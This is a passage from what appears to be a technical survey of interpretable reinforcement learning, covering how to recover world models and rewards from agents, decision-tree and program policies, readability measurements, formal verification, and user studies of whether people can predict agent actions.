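The method is to give the agent a series of either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose that moving right on a slippery floor works 75% of the time. The agent must try the move nine times, aiming for either exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and its first action shows which it has chosen. Seven successes is the most likely result, so a perfect agent prefers seven to either six or eight. It therefore switches from choosing r + 1 to choosing r at r = 7, which gives an estimate of (7 + 0.5)/10, or 0.75, for the probability that the move works.

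This result and the impossibility argument can both be true because they start from different information. In the argument of Yau and colleagues, the explainer has the values for a single reward. Richens and colleagues can set the agent new goals. In the two grids above, an agent trained only to reach the goal may go right from the top-left cell in both. But if it can also follow the instruction "pass through the top-right cell on the way", it will go right in the first grid and down in the second. (To meet the theorem's conditions, the agent would also have to be able to leave the goal.)

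The goals must have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal even if nothing about the size of the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

Yau and colleagues aim to recover the agent's own expectations, including mistaken ones, while Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities. The badly trained blackjack agent is not competent enough for their theorem to apply. If we assume that an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is part of what an explanation would have to establish. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

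Few agents are competent at every goal, and Lu and colleagues prove that any imperfect agent without memory falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. For a perfect agent on the slippery floor, nine attempts give an error of at most 0.05, compared with 0.22 from the earlier bound. However, their algorithm needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent has learned a transition the tester already understands but cannot discover an unknown one.

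In practice, recovering the model may require less than the theorem assumes. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank at about the rate the theorem gives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose actions at random.

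A recovered model can simulate the agent's future, but small errors build up. If a move works 99% of the time, the probability that it works 50 times in a row is about 61%, but a model that estimates 95% per move would predict only 8%. Most of the readable policies described so far pursue a single reward and accept no other goals, so this method could not recover a model from them.

### Whether the goal can be read off

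Someone who knows exactly what an agent will do may still not know what it is trying to achieve. If the reward in the grid were 0 in the goal and −1 everywhere else, instead of 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else, the same actions would be optimal. An observer therefore could not tell from the agent's actions whether it seeks the goal or avoids the other cells.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much different kinds of evidence reveal about a reward. One well-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

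$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the grid, let Φ be 10 in the top-right cell and 0 elsewhere. Entering that cell then earns a reward of 9.9, as if the cell were valuable. Leaving it on the next move earns −10, or −9.9 after discounting. The two rewards cancel out, so the optimal policies do not change.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even a list of all the optimal actions in every state cannot rule out any such change, or any other change that keeps the same actions optimal. Someone who knows the transitions can learn much more from Q-values, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value gives the immediate reward. This reward is 98.01 − 0.99 × 99 = 0 for going right from the top-left cell, and 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 for any action in the goal.

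Q-values leave some ambiguity about the reward if it depends on where the agent lands. Suppose an action leads to a dry floor half the time and a wet one otherwise. A reward of 2 for dry and 0 for wet has the same average as a reward of 1 for each, so the Q-values are the same. If the floor later becomes wet all the time, the first reward gives 0 and the second gives 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transitions change, a reward inferred from Q-values could take essentially any average value. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, much as setting it several goals reveals the transitions.

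Designers usually know the reward because they wrote it, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. Marton and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with lava. It learned to follow the wall, which earned full reward until they moved the goal.

An explanation also depends on which expected consequences the agent is acting for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the spacecraft example, giving "do nothing" the same crash penalty as firing the engine would raise its total from 41 to 47, above the 45 for firing the engine. By this test, the agent fires the engine to avoid a crash. Giving "do nothing" the same fuel penalty instead would lower its total from 41 to 33, so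 the agent expects to burn fuel but does not fire the engine in order to burn it.

### What the agent has to record

Take the claim that an agent chose action a over action b because it expects X. For a machine, "expects" can only mean that it has computed a prediction of X. To prove the claim, someone would need the following:

- The agent's predictions of X for both a and b, saved at the moment of the decision. If it predicted X equally for both, X cannot be the reason, and later training may overwrite the predictions.
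- Evidence that the predictions concern the policy the agent really follows, including how it breaks ties. Predictions learned for a different policy describe a future that the agent will not bring about.
- The function that turned the predictions into a choice, and proof that it had no other input. One can then give both actions the same prediction of X and check whether the preference disappears.
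- The reward, or the weights in that function, to separate what the agent acts for from side effects.

To show that the expectation was also correct, the agent would have to log what happened next.

Suppose an agent in the grid predicts how much discounted time it will spend in the goal after each action, and picks the action with the highest prediction. In the top-left cell, it predicts 98.01 for going right and 97.03 for going up. We can prove that it goes right instead of up because it expects to spend more time in the goal. The same explanation is false for why it goes right instead of down, because both predictions are 98.01 and the agent goes right only because of its tie-breaking rule.

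The one-test tree makes no predictions, so we can accurately say that going right leads to the goal, but not that the tree goes right because it expects to reach the goal. A designer can add a record like that of Yau and colleagues, updated with the tree's own actions, to show the reader what each action leads to. An agent built like that of Lin and colleagues does act on its expectations, but a neural network produces them, and nobody can read from the network's weights why the agent expects one future over another.

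## Testing whether the finished agent is understandable

A designer who has trained a small decision tree or a short program still has to test whether people understand it. The most direct test is to show people the policy and ask them what the agent will do. Because such user studies are slow and expensive, many researchers start with measurements that don't require human participants, and some never run a user study.

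### Measuring the policy without readers

Counting leaves works for comparing two trees, but not for comparing a tree with a neural network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* proposes two measurements that apply to both, one for each sense of simulatability. The first is the time a computer takes to choose an action, a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand. The second is the size of the program in bytes, a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

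Both measurements depend on how the program is written. Most code passes the state to a library with a single command, which hides the arithmetic. When the researchers measured such code, policies of the same class had almost equal measurements, however many parameters they had. They therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python that carries out one operation at a time, which they call unfolding.

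Their example is a linear policy for the hill-climbing task MountainCar. The unfolded program computes three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\ \text{no push} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\ \text{push right} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054\end{aligned}$$

The agent takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, when the car is moving right at 0.02, the action scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the agent pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the agent pushes left. It mostly pushes the way the car is already going, which builds momentum. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons, which a person could do on paper.

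The researchers distilled about 40,000 policies from trained networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, in which the agents received lists of object properties instead of pixels. The policies were linear maps, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks.

Trees chose their actions faster than networks did because a tree runs only the tests on one path. However, some networks took up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters, because a tree's program has to contain every branch. The networks had at most 16 neurons in a layer, so the result does not show that an ordinary deep network is readable.

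Neither measurement accounts for what the features mean. Computing time is also a distorted measure of human effort. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as fast as it checks whether one number is larger than another, but a person takes much longer to do the multiplication.

### How much reward a readable policy gives up

No class of policy had the best balance of readability and reward on every task. Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state dimensions, and the running robot HalfCheetah, which has 17, but no class solved Seaquest, which has 180. On Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability reached the required score.

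To find out which tasks allow readable policies, the researchers trained a model to predict both measurements from a task's properties. The number of state dimensions was the strongest predictor, with an importance of 81% for time and 36% for size. This is partly because a linear policy needs a weight for every pair of feature and action, which makes 6 weights for MountainCar and 3,240 for Seaquest. The study covered only 16 tasks, so the percentages may not hold for others.

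A distilled tree can pass the threshold for "solved" and still score far below the network it copies. The threshold for HalfCheetah was 3,000 points. A tree that Ringer and Tokic distilled for the same robot scored 5,023, but the network it copied scored 8,898.

Ringer and Tokic also measured how reward changes as a tree shrinks. Their method removes the branches that the agent visits least, runs the smaller policy, and undoes the change if the reward falls too far. These are some of the steps for a version of LunarLander where the agent sets the engines' power:

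| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

A score of 200 counts as solving the task, so the tree with 32 leaves passes and the one with 126 does not. But the reported spread around these averages is between 91 and 150 points, so chance may explain some of the differences. A designer who picks the best of many pruned trees will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck, and should test it again on new episodes. The study of the 40,000 distilled policies ran each selected policy for another 100 episodes for this reason.

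Another way to keep a tree small is to put more into its leaves. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) trains trees whose leaves contain linear formulas, and lets the designer limit how many features each formula uses. With eight leaves, the results on LunarLander were:

| Policy | Parameters | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one feature per formula | 69 | 190 |
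| Tree, two features per formula | 101 | 258 |
| Tree, three features per formula | 133 | 276 |
| Tree, all eight features | 165 | 301 |
| Large neural network | 68,610 | 299 |

The largest of these trees matches the network with about 0.2% of its parameters. But after following a path through the tree, a reader still has to calculate two formulas with eight features each, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how the depth of the tree and the length of the formulas relate to interpretability. The table therefore shows how much reward a designer would give up by using a tree, but not how much easier the agent would be to understand.

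The choice of comparison also affects how large the trade-off looks. In a simulation of traffic on a multi-lane ring road, the researchers report that their trees beat neural networks by 33% on average. That average covers three networks, one of which did very badly, and the gain over the best of the three was about 3%.

*ReShap* reports a LunarLander experiment in which the model that matched a network's actions more often earned a lower return. A tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states and earned 46% of the network's return. A logistic regression chose the same action in 73% of states but earned 198% of the network's return.

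### Proving a fact about the policy

A formal verifier can answer a narrow question about a policy with certainty. The designer specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and the verifier searches for a state in that range where the policy takes one of those actions. For LunarLander, the designer might check whether the policy ever pushes the lander towards the ground when it is below a certain height. If the verifier finds such a state, the designer has a concrete example of a dangerous decision. If it proves that no such state exists, the policy cannot make that mistake in that range.

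The proof covers only the question asked. A policy that never fires any engine would pass this check and then crash.

A program can verify a tree leaf by leaf. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes how to find the smallest change to a state that would alter the action. The program starts with a box that contains every state and splits it at each test until each leaf has its own box. For every leaf with a different action, it then calculates how far each feature would have to move to enter that leaf's box. The largest of these movements is the distance to the leaf, and the distance to the nearest leaf is the size of the smallest change. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features.

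In the four-cell grid, an agent in the bottom-left cell has x = 0.5 and goes right. The leaf for "down" covers every state with x above 1, so x has to rise by just over 0.5 and y can stay the same. (The formula printed in the paper takes the smallest movement instead of the largest, which would wrongly give zero.)

The study of the 40,000 policies also measured how long neural networks take to verify in practice. It generated 500 random queries for each task and timed those where the verifier proved that no matching state exists. Verification time grew exponentially as the networks became less readable by the two measurements. The experiment left out trees because they need different software, so the times would not be comparable. The results therefore show that large networks take longer to verify than small ones, but not that trees are faster to verify than networks.

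The researchers present this result as support for their two measurements. But adding neurons increases running time, program size and verification time, so all three would rise together even if none of them were related to human understanding.

### Asking people to work out one action

In most user studies of readable policies, participants receive a policy and a state and work out which action the policy will choose. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. Participants traced each policy for five states and then rated it. They rated the tree and the list as significantly more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

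The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable, which biased the comparison in the network's favor. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. But the main results are ratings and times, not how often people predicted the right action.

The 2022 work on trees with formulas in their leaves only planned a user study, but the later *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports one with 34 participants that measured accuracy. Participants calculated the acceleration and lane change that a driving policy would choose, three times for each of three formats: a tree, the same tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network. They were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also much faster with the tree and the paragraph than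 with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Results for the tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly.

Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic helped participants in this study, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because the first questions were easier. Accuracy was slightly lower with the picture. The picture's failure to help makes sense if participants were only doing arithmetic, since someone can calculate a formula correctly without thinking about cars.

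These studies support the ranking by computing time, which puts trees ahead of networks, but they don't show whether either measurement can rank two trees. To test that, researchers would have to vary the size of a policy and count people's mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from a study of ordinary prediction, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), in which participants worked through decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, and the researchers counted the operations each model required. People did best with trees and consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations. But only networks were that large, so people could have failed because of something about networks other than the number of operations.

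By that rough standard, the linear MountainCar policy is easy, with 14 operations. A linear policy for Seaquest, with 3,240 multiplications, is hopeless.

### Asking people about behaviour

Some studies test something closer to what users need to know. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online watched a simulated car on a highway and predicted its next set of actions from five options. They did this first without help and then with an explanation in one of four formats, including a decision tree and written text. People predicted better with the tree than with text but preferred the text. Experience with computing also affected the results.

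Asking people which policy they find most interpretable can give the wrong answer. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 19 AI experts, who compared the interpretability of four kinds of policy for Pong. They were told they did not have to read the policies carefully. Their answers show which format looks readable to experts, but this may not be the format that lets someone predict what the agent will do.

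Everyone in the highway study first made predictions without an explanation, so any improvement in the second phase could come partly from practice. This does not affect the comparison between formats.

Finding faults is another useful task. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets people search recordings of an agent. A user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4", and the system turns them into a logical formula and plays clips that match. One agent, trained to guide a frog across a road, sometimes made it hop backwards for no apparent reason. A user could investigate by asking for clips in which the frog hops back even though the road ahead is clear.

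The first of two user studies found that people without technical training could use and understand these queries. In the second, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at identifying faulty behaviour with the search system than with a fixed selection of clips. They also formed their own theories about the agent and checked them.

This system treats the agent as a black box, so it can work equally well for a tree and a deep network. It would make a good baseline for evaluating a readable policy. If people find as many faults by watching clips of a network as by reading a tree, the tree has not helped them with that task. But clips cannot rule out a fault, because the agent may not have met the situation that triggers it during recording.

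### Passing the test without understanding the agent

People can score well on a tracing test without understanding the policy. *ReShap* gave 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in four states. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed outputs of a vision network. In one example, a reader checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and concludes that the agent takes action 7. This only requires comparing numbers, so the reader can do it without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost.

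The researchers also had a language model put this path into words. Its explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. The LunarLander trees in the same study avoid the problem because their inputs are physical quantities, such as the speed of descent.

The researchers also cut the published trees to three levels to make them readable, but the scores they report belong to the full trees. Being able to trace the short version does not show that a person can trace the full policy that earned the reward. The four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the first test in the published tree uses feature 13, so participants probably worked with a different tree from the published one.

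A useless agent can also be perfectly predictable. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree was a single leaf, which has the best possible score for size, speed and agreement. Researchers therefore have to report the agent's reward with any test of understanding.

A policy can also have meaningful inputs and clear steps while its overall behaviour remains hard to understand. Langton's ant is a program that walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and the square changes colour as the ant moves on. As a policy, this is a decision tree with one test, so anyone can predict the next move. On a grid that starts out white, the ant wanders without any visible pattern for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats the same 104 moves forever, building a straight diagonal road that nothing in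 the rule suggests.

Something similar happens with agents trained for real tasks. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node decision tree for playing Pong had a fault near the edge of the screen that only an automatic prover revealed. Azeem and colleagues say their readable controllers are hard to understand mostly because of how the agent combines different behaviours over time.

Adding up the measurements over a whole episode does not solve this. In the study that timed the 40,000 policies, the trade-offs stayed the same when the researchers used total computing time per episode. They also point out that episode length can depend on the policy. In a task that ends when the agent succeeds, a better agent finishes sooner and would seem easier to understand.

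### From policy size to errors over an episode

A designer would like to know how wrong people's forecasts will be for a policy of a given size. The earlier bound on a mistaken forecast, for a reader who knows how the world responds, supplies part of the answer. Let e(k) be the reader's error rate for a policy of size k, and let c be the most that a single wrong prediction can change the forecast. The bound then becomes

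$$|\text{actual return} - \text{forecast}| \le \frac{c\, e(k)}{1-\gamma}$$

Researchers can estimate c with a simulator by correcting one prediction at a time and measuring how much the forecast changes. But nobody has measured how e(k) grows with the size of a reinforcement learning policy, and no theory predicts this growth.

Existing studies are also too small to establish that e(k) is low. Even if every participant answers correctly, the true error rate could still be above zero, and a standard calculation gives the highest rate that is plausible at 95% confidence. At γ = 0.99, where the largest possible return is 100, the consequences are:

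| Predictions, all correct | Error rate could still be | Forecast error if c is 2 | Forecast error if c is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% | up to 7.8 | no useful limit |
| 200 | 1.5% | up to 3 | no useful limit |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 0.2 | up to 10 |

In the study by Silva and colleagues, 15 participants made a total of 75 predictions for each policy, and the 50 participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study made a total of 200. With so few predictions, even perfect scores would be weak evidence that people understand an agent that can fail permanently after one unexpected action. The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent and concern states drawn from the agent's own experience. Asking 50 people about the same four states provides much less information than 200 independent predictions would.

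People who can accurately predict an agent's single actions may not be able to predict whole episodes. Someone who has a minute to trace one decision may get it right, but to forecast a whole episode people skim the policy and form a rough idea of what it does, so a study has to test that rough idea. Participants could see a starting state and predict where the agent will be after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and whether it will have failed by then. The researchers would vary the size of the policy while keeping the feature names and the task the same. They would also need a comparison group that sees only clips of the agent. Some of the policies should have deliberate faults, to test whether readers notice when the agent is about to go wrong.
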